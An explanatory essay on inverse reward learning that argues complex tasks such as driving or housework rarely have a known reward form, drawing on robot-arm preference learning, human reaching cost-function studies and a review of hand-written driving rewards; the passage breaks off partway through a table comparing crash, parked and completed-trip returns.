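# Why complex human tasks rarely have a known reward form, and what this limits in inverse reward learning

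## Reward functions, and what it means to assume their form

Inverse reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from what the person does, such as demonstrating a task, correcting a robot's movement or choosing between two options. The learner infers a reward function, a rule that scores situations or courses of action by how good they are for the task. The main case is inverse reinforcement learning, which works from demonstrations. It is appealing in robotics because people can often demonstrate a task well even when they could not write a reward function for it.

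Most of these methods need a reward form in advance, meaning a formula with open parameters, such as a weighted sum whose weights the learner will fit. If no setting of the parameters comes close to what the person wants, more data will not fix the result. The methods' usefulness for tasks such as driving or housework therefore depends largely on whether anyone knows a suitable formula.

### The decision problem and its inverse

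The standard setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step. A state describes the world at one moment, such as the angles of a robot arm's joints and the positions of the objects around it. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as turning a joint. Each action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A policy is the agent's rule for acting. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) defines it as a mapping from states to probability distributions over actions. The reward function assigns a number to every state (or every pair of state and action), and the return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers along it. Many papers discount later rewards, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1.

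Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy with a high expected return. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the inverse problem as inferring a reward function R from a policy that someone computed from R. In practice, the policy is a person's behavior, and the learner sees only some of their trajectories. Abbeel and Ng use highway driving to explain why a learner would infer the reward instead of copying the person. Traffic is different every time, so replaying the expert's path would not work, but a reward function can still rank the options in traffic that the expert never met.

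The inverse problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any demonstration. Ng and Russell (2000) called this ambiguity degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) still cite the all-zero reward when they call the inverse problem ill-posed in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner therefore needs assumptions from outside the data, both about the form of the reward and about how a person's behaviour depends on it.

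### The linear form and the noisy-rational model

The most familiar reward form is the linear reward:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φᵢ is a feature, a measured quantity such as speed or distance to an obstacle, and the weight wᵢ sets how much that feature counts. The designer supplies the features, and the learner fits the weights. The return of a trajectory ξ is the sum of its rewards, so it is also a weighted sum: R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) holds the total of each feature along the trajectory. Two trajectories with the same totals get the same return under every w, so fitting the weights cannot make the learner prefer one of them.

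For the person's behaviour, the usual assumption is the noisy-rational model, in which people choose better options exponentially more often:

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′))

The sum runs over all trajectories ξ′ that the person could have chosen. The parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows their choice converges on the best trajectory. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derives this formula, without a separate β, from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over trajectories reproduce the feature totals in a set of demonstrations, and the method uses the one that adds no preference among trajectories beyond that match.

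### A robot arm carrying a cup

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, work with a household robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a kitchen table on which a laptop stands. A person takes hold of the arm and guides it through the motion, and the robot infers from this what the person cares about. Its reward form has three features. Written as a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, it is

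C(ξ) = w₁E(ξ) + w₂T(ξ) + w₃L(ξ)

where, with xₜ for the position at step t,

- E(ξ) = Σ ‖(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)/Δt‖² measures efficiency. It adds up squared speeds, so a roundabout motion in the same time costs more.
- T(ξ) = Σ ‖xₜ − x_table‖ adds up the distance to the table, so carrying the cup high costs more.
- L(ξ) = Σ max(0, r − ‖xₜ − x_laptop‖) is a penalty for closeness to the laptop. It is zero outside a sphere of radius r and grows as the cup approaches the centre.

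The weights decide which motion is best. Take two invented paths with the same number of steps and the same height above the table:

| Path | E | T | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Around the laptop | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Under the weights (0.8, 0, 0.6), the straight path costs 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.0 and the detour costs 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so the robot goes over the laptop. Under (0.6, 0, 0.8), the costs become 4.4 and 3.6, so the robot takes the detour.

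Inference uses the same arithmetic to work back from a person's choice to the weights. Suppose these two paths are the only options, β is 1, and the person guides the arm around the laptop. The first set of weights gave that choice a probability of 31% and the second set gave it 69%, so the demonstration favours the second set by a factor of about 2.2. With β at 5 the factor is about 55, because a choice by a more reliable person is stronger evidence. The two paths have equal table totals, which cancel, so the demonstration gives no direct evidence about w₂. To provide that evidence, someone would have to show the robot a motion that trades height against something else.

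Both sets of weights have length one (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Bobu and colleagues point out that multiplying every weight by a number c and dividing β by c leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so strong preferences and reliable choices look the same in the data. They therefore fix the length of the weight vector at one, because otherwise they could not compare values of β across sets of weights.

### What a reward form settles in advance

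Before any data arrive, a reward form has settled which features exist, how they combine, and whether history matters.

Choosing the features is a judgement, and people who know a chore well can choose differently. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate an arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop. This is nearly the same chore as the one above, and Bobu worked on both. Their task-relevant features are the distances to the laptop, to the table and to a human, and how upright the cup stays. This list drops efficiency and adds two new features. Merker and colleagues also deliberately include distractors, such as an apple and a bowl. An unnecessary feature does limited harm in principle, since its weight can go to zero, but a feature missing from the list can never acquire a weight.

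Combining features in a weighted sum fixes the trade-off between them for all circumstances. If keeping clear of the laptop is worth a certain loss of efficiency with a full cup, it is worth the same loss with an empty one. A designer who wants the laptop to matter only when the cup is full has to add a feature, such as closeness multiplied by fullness. Extra features can therefore make up for this restriction, provided that the designer knows what to add. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for each pair of state and action, a linear reward can express any reward function of states and actions. But each weight then applies to only one pair, so evidence about one state no longer carries over to its neighbours.

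*HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) assumes a form for the reward function R because, it argues, observing enough data to learn R exactly is typically impractical. Its general form is R(s,a) = g(f(s,a); θ), where f measures the features, θ holds the parameters and g can be any rule for combining the two. The linear reward is the special case in which g is a weighted sum.

Most reward forms are also Markov: the reward depends only on the current state and action (and the next state), whatever happened earlier. The efficiency feature is Markov because speed can be computed from two successive positions. The task "wipe the table, then put the cup down" is not, because a cup on the table earns reward only if the wiping came first, and the arm's joint angles don't show whether it did. Krishnan and colleagues use the example of parallel parking, in which a car has to pull up before it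 backs in. They add k yes/no entries to the state to record which sub-goals the agent has already reached. The reward is then Markov again, and a linear form over the enlarged state is enough. The added complexity grows with k, whereas a complete record of the past grows exponentially with the length of the task. This method assumes that a list of sub-goals captures everything that matters about the past.

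### Well-specified and misspecified families

A form's reward family is the set of reward functions it can express. For the cup, the family contains every cost that some choice of w₁, w₂ and w₃ produces. A family is well specified if it contains a reward function close to what the person wants, and misspecified otherwise. Bobu and colleagues compare the family with a true cost, which may encode any consistent preference ordering over trajectories. They speak of misspecification when that cost is far from everything in the family. The three-feature family cannot express a preference for keeping the cup away from the person's body, because none of its features refers to the body.

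Under this definition, the assumed form only has to come close to the true reward function. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward equals a weighted sum plus an error term, their learner falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest value of that error. This is reassuring when the designer has good reason to think the error is small, but the result doesn't provide that reason. If the weighted sum leaves out a large part of the reward, the bound is too loose to be useful.

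A learner can also assume a suitable family of rewards but the wrong model of the person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate, who study this error, write that most algorithms assume perfect optimality, the noisy-rational model, or a related entropy-based model, and that all of these will usually be wrong about real people to some degree. They find that the optimality model is highly sensitive to such errors and the noisy-rational model is robust to at least moderate ones, but none of the models tolerates a wrong discount factor. Robustness to errors about behaviour does not help when the reward family is missing a feature.

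A neural network also assumes a form for the reward, because it is a formula with a great many open parameters. Bobu and colleagues place neural networks on the same scale as quadratic costs and temporal logic, and warn that even complex models may not cover everything a person could want. A network that receives only the three cup features can transform and combine them in complicated ways, but it still has no information about the person's body.

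The claim that complex tasks have no known reward form must mean that nobody knows in advance of a manageable family of reward functions that contains the right one. A family is manageable if a learner can fit it from the amount of data people can give. The claim cannot mean that no formula with parameters covers these tasks, because a table with one entry for every pair of state and action is such a formula, and it can represent every reward function of states and actions.

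Some methods try to avoid choosing the reward's form in advance. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli say that theirs, unlike most existing algorithms, does not need a specified space of functions in which to search for the reward. It builds the features from the expert's behaviour instead. Small changes to an optimal policy's parameters leave the expected return unchanged to first order, so the method constructs features that span the reward functions for which this is true of the expert's policy. Many reward functions meet this condition, so the demonstrations alone do not determine the reward, and the method needs a further mathematical criterion to choose one.

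### Why early methods chose linear rewards

The linear reward became standard for good practical reasons. Ng and Russell used a table of rewards for finite state spaces and a linear approximation for those that might be infinite. To deal with degeneracy, they looked for the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. These choices make the inverse problem a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

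Abbeel and Ng found that a linear reward also lets a policy match an expert's return without necessarily recovering the true weights. The expected return of a policy is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of the policy's expected discounted feature totals. A policy that matches the expert's feature totals therefore matches the expert's return, whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is negligible.

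The linear assumption reduces the number of demonstrations needed. In Abbeel and Ng's theorem, the number that suffices grows slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. In a test on a 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, the learner approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than methods that copied actions directly needed. In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstrated driving per style were enough for the learner to reproduce five styles at least qualitatively, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. Abbeel and Ng called the linear assumption "fairly unrestrictive" if the features are rich enough, and left non-linear rewards and the automatic construction of features as open problems.

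Ziebart and colleagues then applied the linear form to a much larger dataset. When transitions are deterministic, fitting the weights under their model is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 states and collected over 100,000 miles of driving from 25 taxi drivers. The reward's 22 features counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by kind. On trips held back from training, the most likely route under the model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a prediction based on expected travel time. The comparison included no non-linear reward, so it does not show whether another form would have done better. They also expected drivers to trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but none of the 22 features measures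 stress or safety directly.

By 2015, the limits of the linear form had become a research topic. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists several early methods that rely on a weighted combination of hand-selected features, then later work that sought to overcome the limits of linear models. The linear reward is still in use. Shah and colleagues use it in 2026, together with the maximum-entropy likelihood, to separate the preferences of two simulated travellers on a small grid, one who likes grass and one who likes rocks. Merker and colleagues use it for robot arms with seven joints, in simulation and in a study with human participants. Their features may come from a designer, a learning method or a large language model given a description of the task, and the learner then fits a weighted sum over whatever features it receives. Neither paper treats the linear form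 as needing a defence, though two papers cannot establish how common the choice is across the field.

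## The argument that complex tasks have no known reward form

Researchers have made parts of this argument for two decades, mostly in the introductions to papers that go on to propose a learning method. Put together, it has four premises:

1. What people want from a complex task depends on many features.
2. Nobody can list all these features in advance, because new situations make new ones matter.
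3. How people trade the features off varies with context, and their knowledge of it is largely tacit, meaning that they use it without being able to state it.
4. No independent test certifies that a proposed reward form is complete.

The conclusion is that a manageable reward form fixed in advance will usually leave out the right reward function.

### Many features and no complete list

The features that matter in driving add up quickly. Abbeel and Ng mention a safe following distance, the curb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a wish not to change lanes too often, then end the list with "and so on". The list omits an ambulance coming up from behind and a ball rolling into the road, and any driver could add more. Narrower tasks can also depend on features that few people would think of. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) mentions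 earlier work on table tennis whose features included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow.

The argument also needs the premise that nobody can list every relevant feature in advance, since even a long list could be complete. Bobu and colleagues point out that the designer of a household robot may not know how the people in a home want it to treat their belongings. In one of their examples, a person tries to teach the robot to handle fragile objects with care, but the robot has no measure of fragility. The designer could add one after hearing about the problem, but the next home may have a sleeping baby, and then noise matters. The designer could not learn this from earlier demonstrations, because data in which a feature never varies cannot show whether people care about it.

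A feature has to be a measured quantity, so the premise is about features that somebody knows how to measure. This limits how far a designer can shorten the list by describing features more broadly. "Damage to anything the owner values" would cover vases, furniture and much else in a single feature, but a robot that could measure it would already know most of what it was supposed to learn.

### How people trade features off

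Abbeel and Ng write that they can drive competently but do not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well". *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation*, a paper about a robotic car, reports that engineers face the same difficulty. Good results typically require careful hand-tuning of the trade-offs between cost terms, and demonstrating a few good trajectories is often much easier. These expert accounts of what is hard are modest evidence that knowledge of how to drive well is tacit.

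Since the 1980s, researchers studying human movement have tried to write down the cost function that people minimise when they reach for something. Reaching is about as simple as purposeful human behaviour gets. It mainly involves the shoulder and elbow, often takes less than a second, and can be recorded precisely in a laboratory. The table lists some of the proposals, where x is the position of the hand, q is the joint angles and τ is the torques (turning forces) at the joints.

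| Cost | Formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Hand jerk | ∫ ‖d³x/dt³‖² dt | Abrupt changes in the hand's acceleration |
| Joint acceleration | ∫ ‖d²q/dt²‖² dt | Sharp speeding up or slowing down of the joints |
| Torque change | ∫ ‖dτ/dt‖² dt | Sudden changes in turning force |
| Energy | ∫ Σ abs(τᵢ dqᵢ/dt) dt | Mechanical work at the joints |
| Endpoint variance | Variance of the hand's final position | Scatter in where the hand lands |

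For movements between two points in a horizontal plane, several of these costs predict much the same movement, with a nearly straight path and a speed that rises and falls in a bell shape. To tell the costs apart, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, asked 20 people to close their eyes and touch a tall vertical bar at any height they liked. Each person made 20 movements from each of five starting postures. Because people could choose the height, the costs predicted visibly different movements. The researchers took eight costs from the literature and searched for the weighted sum that best reproduced each person's average movements. For each set of weights, they computed the optimal movement, compared it with the recorded one, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference.

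For 15 of the 20 people, the best sum was essentially a mixture of energy and joint acceleration. On average across all 20, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness about 35%. Berret and colleagues then tested a simplified mixture with the same two weights for everyone. It reproduced the curvature of the paths. Neither cost did so alone, because energy bent some paths too far one way and joint acceleration bent them the other way. The mixture was less accurate than joint smoothness alone at predicting where the finger touched the bar, with an error of about 8 cm against 5 cm.

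The contribution of each cost also changed with the starting posture, and Berret and colleagues suggest that the weights may change too. They cite an experiment in which fatigue altered how people weighed accuracy against energy, and they expect energy to count for less when someone tries to jump as high as possible. But they also warn that a theory that lets the brain combine different objectives for each task could explain almost any result, and might be impossible to refute.

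Later studies have not settled which costs matter. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016) compared a composite cost with three simpler ones. The composite missed the recorded movements by 5.5 cm on average, and a purely kinematic cost, which considers only the geometry and timing of the motion, missed by 6.2 cm, a difference that was not statistically significant. Energy alone did worst, at 15.5 cm, although it had been among the best single costs in the bar experiment. *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement* (2026) proposes a trade-off between time, energy and smoothness. It multiplies the movement's duration by a weighted sum of squared speed and squared jerk over the movement, so the cost is not a plain weighted sum of the three.

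One reason for the disagreement is that quite different cost functions can predict the same movement. Many earlier cost functions based on energy or effort had failed to predict smooth reaches, so smoothness seemed to serve accuracy. In *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, Wong, Cluff and colleagues (2021) had ten people swing their arms back and forth at different frequencies and measured their oxygen consumption. The swings became smaller as they became faster, which kept mechanical power constant, but net energy use still more than tripled when the frequency rose 2.3-fold. The researchers attribute the increase to the energy needed to change muscle force quickly. They added a term for this to a cost function for mechanical work and computed the reach between two points that minimised the total. The predicted speed profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the observed one.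 Minimising squared torque change instead gave 0.98, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they also cannot distinguish minimising energy from minimising endpoint variance.

Whether two possible objectives can be told apart can also depend on what the researcher assumes about the body. In *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback* (2023), minimising effort and minimising jerk led to different movements in the simpler version of the model. When the controller also included impedance, meaning how strongly the limb resists a push, both objectives reproduced human behaviour equally well.

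Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) challenge part of the premise in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They refitted recordings of 15 people from the bar experiment, using seven costs whose weights could change during the movement. Joint acceleration dominated, especially near the start and end. Torque change contributed in the middle, and energy mattered little, contrary to the 2011 result. A single time-varying cost, shared by all 15 people and all five postures, predicted the joint angles better than the earlier fixed weights.

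The size of that improvement is uncertain. Mehrdad and colleagues put it at 27.65%, but the overall average they use appears to repeat one posture's figure from another of their analyses. Their errors for the five postures average about 12.5 degrees, against 15.7 for the fixed weights, an improvement of about 20%. The new cost also has a separate set of seven weights for roughly every two time steps, so it should fit better than fixed weights anyway. If the result holds up, the trade-off changes during a reach but in much the same way for everyone, so context would matter and a common formula could still exist.

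No one yet has a formula that covers reaching in general. *A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions* (2018) notes that researchers had verified the classic models only in specific settings. *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance* (2023) says that efficiency and comfort often conflict when people reach around an obstacle, and that the factors involved vary from person to person. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) still lists a unified cost function for a wide range of movements among the field's challenges.

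The comparison with household robots is limited because these cost functions describe how a body controls itself, and someone who wants a cup brought to the table may not care about the torque in the robot's elbow. But the difficulty of inferring the formula carries over. Researchers who study reaching still disagree about which terms belong in it, even with precise recordings, a short list of physically meaningful candidates and forty years of work, and a designer of household robots has less to start with.

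### Why no test certifies a form

Researchers can test a proposed set of costs. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, measure how far an observed movement y lies from the nearest movement x that would be optimal under some weighting of the chosen costs:

p* = min ‖y − x‖², where x minimises α₁f₁ + … + αₘfₘ for some weights α

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. If p* is large, no weighting explains the movement and the designer should change the set. Computing p* exactly is usually intractable, so Bečanović and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds, and a large lower bound is enough to reject the set.

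A small p* is much less informative. Suppose a robot has two costs for the height h at which it carries a cup, in centimetres above the table: (h − 10)² and (h − 50)². With weight α on the first and 1 − α on the second, the best height is 50 − 40α, so the set can explain any height between 10 and 50. If someone carries the cup at 80 cm, that is 30 cm away from any height the set can explain, and the test rejects the set. If someone carries it at 30 cm, the set fits perfectly, with α = ½. But that person may be carrying it there only to stay below a low-hanging lamp, which neither cost includes. In a room without the lamp, the robot will still carry the cup at 30 cm.

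This is again the ambiguity that Finn and colleagues note in inverse reward learning, where many costs induce the same behaviour. A more flexible form can make the problem harder to see. Bobu and colleagues warn that an expressive model may fit some explanation to each thing a person does, so that a missing feature looks like slight noise. Only much more input would then show that no single explanation covers everything the person does.

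Evidence from outside the behaviour can support including a term, but it doesn't show that the list of terms is complete. The oxygen measurements of Wong and colleagues are independent evidence that fast changes in muscle force use energy, which is a reason to include that term in a cost function for reaching. Other terms may belong there too. For a household task, it is hard to say what the equivalent measurement would be. The designer can ask people whether the list of features is complete, but they may not notice that the lamp is missing from it until the robot hits the lamp.

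Nobody can be sure that a reward form is complete, but it doesn't follow that reward forms are usually incomplete. Almost no scientific model can be shown to be complete, and many are good. Showing that reward forms are usually incomplete would require a record of forms that looked adequate and then failed when the task changed. Research on arm reaching provides one. Berret and colleagues found that torque change and effort, which earlier studies had supported, often could not predict even the direction of the movement to the bar. Reward functions that engineers have written for driving could provide another.

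### A table can express any Markov reward

A table with one entry per state can express any Markov reward, so a complete form may already seem to be available. This is an objection to premise 2, because a table needs no list of features.

The table can learn little from demonstrations. If thirty yes/no facts describe a kitchen, the table has 2³⁰ entries, which is more than a billion, and a demonstration of 100 steps visits at most about 100 of them. The person's choices also give some evidence about states they could easily have entered but did not. But for a state far from any in the demonstrations, such as the first time a tea towel lies on a hot stove, the entry can take any value without changing the fit. A feature such as "distance between cloth and heat" would let the learner apply what it learned in other kitchens. Theorems which show that large neural networks can approximate almost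 any function are of limited value for the same reason, since a learner may not infer the right reward even when its network can express it.

The table doesn't remove the need for a list either. Someone had to choose the thirty facts, and if fragility is not among them, a crystal glass and a plastic cup on the same shelf share one entry. The designer has moved the problem from choosing the reward's features to describing the state, so the objection doesn't refute the claim about manageable forms.

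### Some tasks have a known objective

In chess, the rules define a win, a draw and a loss, so a reward of 1, ½ or 0 at the end of the game fully specifies the objective. On a racetrack, the objective can be lap time plus a rule against leaving the track. These cases contradict premise 1, because few features matter, and premise 4, because the rules establish that the reward is correct. They also show that a task can be hard to do well and still have a simple reward, so complicated behaviour alone does not imply a complicated reward.

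The argument applies only to complex tasks where success depends on what people want and no set of rules defines it. This can happen even in games. A program that plays to win has a known objective, but if a parent wants it to give a child enjoyable games that the child can learn from, the result of each game is only part of the reward.

To learn from a driving objective such as "arrive safely, quickly and comfortably", a learner needs a way to measure each of its terms. *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2019) measures comfort with a formula that combines forward and sideways acceleration. It has one parameter for the largest acceleration a driver accepts, one for the balance between the two directions, and one for how strongly they interact. The formula is a reasonable proposal, but no rule of driving defines comfort as exactly this quantity.

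The reaching experiments also separate the aim of a task from the manner of doing it. Berret and colleagues told people to touch the bar quickly in one movement, so the aim was known. All the disagreement since then has been about which costs made people choose one way of touching it over another. The manner doesn't matter in chess or on the racetrack as long as the rules are followed, but it often matters in a home, where a robot could deliver a cup as asked but swing it past someone's face on the way.

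### An incomplete form may be good enough

Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can be useful without recovering the true reward, but their guarantee holds only when the reward is exactly or nearly a weighted sum of known features. If the argument is right, designers do not know such features. Practical evidence challenges the argument more than this guarantee does.

Menner and colleagues fix the form of a driver's objective in advance. The car should stay in the middle of the lane, keep to a target speed, avoid uncomfortable accelerations and keep its distance from other vehicles. The required gap is a minimum distance plus a safety time multiplied by the car's speed:

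required gap = d_min + tₛ · v

The learner estimates d_min, tₛ, the comfort parameters and how much deviation the driver tolerates for each driver. Four people drove a simulated two-lane oval for 15 minutes on an empty track and then 15 minutes among seven other vehicles. The parameters differed between drivers, and Menner and colleagues conclude that their form can model human motion planning and make automated driving more natural and personal.

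This objection is that the conclusion may not matter even if all four premises are true. It succeeds for uses like this one, because the motion planner already avoids collisions and the learned objective only selects among plans that the planner allows. A missing feature may therefore do no worse than make a passenger uncomfortable. The test also covered only one oval and a target speed of 50 km/h. The formula for the gap includes speed but not the road surface or the vehicle in front, so a single pair of numbers will not fit a driver who leaves more room in the rain or behind a motorcycle.

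Whether a form is good enough therefore depends on where someone uses it. A designer who relies on an incomplete form in a new situation needs a reason to believe that what it leaves out will stay unimportant there. But under Premise 2, new situations change whether those omissions matter. The conclusion still holds as a warning about using a form outside the circumstances in which people have tested it.

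### People may have no consistent reward

Bobu and colleagues assume that the person has a consistent preference ordering over trajectories, which may be false. Suppose someone prefers the quick path to the quiet one, the quiet path to the one that avoids the carpet, and the one that avoids the carpet to the quick one. No reward function of any form can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy R(quick) > R(quiet) > R(carpet-free) > R(quick), which is impossible.

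This objection is more fundamental than the others, because premises 1 and 3 assume that what people want is settled. It is also hard to confirm. The apparent cycle disappears if the person made one of the choices while the baby was asleep, because the paths in that comparison then differed in a feature the researcher did not record. The same choices can therefore be evidence that the person is inconsistent or that the researcher's list of features is incomplete.

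The reaching research shows signs of a milder problem. Two of the 20 people in the bar experiment varied so much between attempts that the fitted costs described them poorly. For the rest, the predicted cost changed little over a stretch of the bar, and Berret and colleagues suggest that people may only try to keep the cost below some threshold. Someone who does this has coarse preferences and finds many movements equally acceptable, so a learner that looks for the exact cost the person minimises will infer preferences among those movements that don't exist. Mehrdad and colleagues likewise grant that humans are not strictly optimal, but defend the optimal-control model as a compact way to describe regularities in movement.

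Without a true reward, the argument has to be about something weaker, such as which behaviour people accept, or would accept after seeing the consequences. Its premises still make sense in these terms, because whether a person accepts a robot's behaviour can depend on many features, including some that nobody foresaw. The conclusion is then that a reward whose form is fixed in advance will usually rate as acceptable some behaviour that people reject. This claim still needs evidence that such failures are usual, but it no longer requires anyone to have a complete and consistent preference ordering.

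### No compact form exists, or none is known

The conclusion has a stronger and a weaker reading. The stronger reading is that no compact reward form exists for tasks such as driving or housework, so any manageable formula will leave out something important. The weaker reading is that nobody currently knows such a form or could show that a candidate was the right one.

The evidence supports the weaker claim. Premises 2 and 4 are about what people can list and test, so they concern knowledge of the reward. Premises 1 and 3 are about the reward itself, but a reward with many features and shifting trade-offs could still follow a compact rule that nobody has found. Research on reaching shows how this could happen. For decades the candidates seemed to be competing explanations, and then Wong and colleagues found that a better account of energy use also predicts the smoothness that others had attributed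 to accuracy. They suggest that energy and accuracy might both contribute to one objective. The shared cost of Mehrdad and colleagues also suggests a single objective for one simple movement, although its many time-dependent weights make it less compact than the fixed sums it replaces.

The strong claim is that no compact reward form exists for a task like housework. Supporting it would take evidence that, for instance, new features of what people want keep appearing at a steady rate and do not follow from the old ones. None of the work on reaching, driving or household robots shows this. The weaker claim, that no such form is known yet, is already a problem for designers, who must choose a form before collecting data. It also leaves room for progress, since a learner that can notice a poor fit and acquire new features does not need the complete form at the start.

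## Driving rewards written by hand

If anyone has a suitable reward form for driving, it is probably the researchers who train simulated cars by reinforcement learning. Their algorithms need a reward function to start, so every project has to produce a complete formula, including all its numbers. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected such formulas and checked whether they rank drives the way people would.

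"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every paper on the subject that Knox and colleagues found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. It examines ten of them, chosen arbitrarily, in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so Knox and colleagues got the missing details of the other nine from those papers' authors.

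### What a driving reward has to measure

Knox and colleagues list eight features that may matter in judging a drive: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last feature covers pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, pollution and the climate. How much each feature should count depends on whose interests the designer includes, and may differ between manufacturers and regions.

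Knox and colleagues tried to define three of these features and had trouble with each. Progress can be measured as the fraction of the route covered, but then a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway has the same average progress as one that cancels every other trip and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues prefer the second service, and no weight on this feature can express that preference. The harm of being dropped off early also depends on the place and the purpose of the trip, because someone on the way to a drug store may need urgent medicine or only a snack. Obedience to the law is hard to score because fines, hours in court and time in prison have no common unit. It is unclear even what to measure for passengers' experience, since late braking can frighten a passenger when the car was never in danger.

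Adding the features up can also be a mistake. Suppose a trip has value only if the car arrives without a collision. Arriving after a collision is then worth nothing, so a weighted sum must give arrival a weight of zero. Avoiding collisions without arriving is also worth nothing, so avoiding collisions must get a weight of zero too, and the sum gives a perfect trip no value. A designer who notices the problem can add a feature for "arrived without a collision".

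Knox and colleagues suggest converting every feature into a single unit, money. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020. Using money would give designers a principled way to set the weights, but they would still need the full list of features and a price for each.

### Rewards for good habits

Standard textbooks advise designers to reward outcomes and let the agent learn how to achieve them. In driving, the most important outcome is arriving, which happens only after thousands of actions, so the agent cannot easily work out which of them contributed. Designers therefore often add rewards for behaviour that usually helps, a practice called reward shaping.

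Of the 19 publications, 13 did this, and Knox and colleagues consider another two arguable. The rewarded habits included keeping to the centre of the lane, staying in the same lane, steering straight and overtaking other vehicles. Good driving sometimes requires breaking each of these habits. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One racing paper reports that its cars did not take the best line, partly because the reward kept them near the middle of the track.

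Shaping can be safe, as in potential-based shaping, where the designer gives every state a score and rewards the agent for the change in score at each step. Whatever a car gains by moving towards a high-scoring place it loses by moving away again, so it cannot collect reward by driving in circles, and the best policy stays the same. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping claimed such a guarantee or separately stated the reward without shaping.

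### A crash compared with staying parked

Knox and colleagues tested the rewards by comparing the returns of three imaginary trips: one in which the car drives perfectly until it crashes halfway, one in which it stays parked, and one in which it reaches the destination. People would rank the crash lowest and the completed trip highest. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten closely studied rewards, and under seven of those nine, the crash had a higher return than staying parked.

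The paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. Its reward at each step is

r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

where Δ stands for the change since the last step, d is distance along the route in metres, v is speed in km/h, c is collision damage, and s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the oncoming lane. On a 1 km route, the car earns 500 for the distance before the crash and 3 for reaching 60 km/h. It loses 2 for swerving into the oncoming lane. By Knox and colleagues' account, damage runs from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car costs 0.00002, as much as a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress is worth. The total is 501, against 0 for staying parked.

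Under this reward, setting off has a higher return than staying parked, even if every trip ends in a crash. This is wrong because a sensible driver stays at home in a severe storm. The reward does not encourage crashing, though, since a completed trip earns more, at 1,003.

The two rewards that passed this test still had to set a reasonable limit on risk. Knox and colleagues looked for the probability p of completing a trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

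G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose staying parked earns 0, a completed trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns −20, and the route is 10 km long. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 10p − 20(1 − p) = 0, so p = 2/3. The car then completes two trips for every crash, driving 20 km on those trips and 5 km before the crash, or 25 km per collision. Under this reward, a car that averages 26 km between collisions earns more on average by driving than by staying parked.

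The table shows four of the nine rewards.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip | Distance per collision at equal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General urban driving (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None: driving always scores higher |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None: driving always scores higher |
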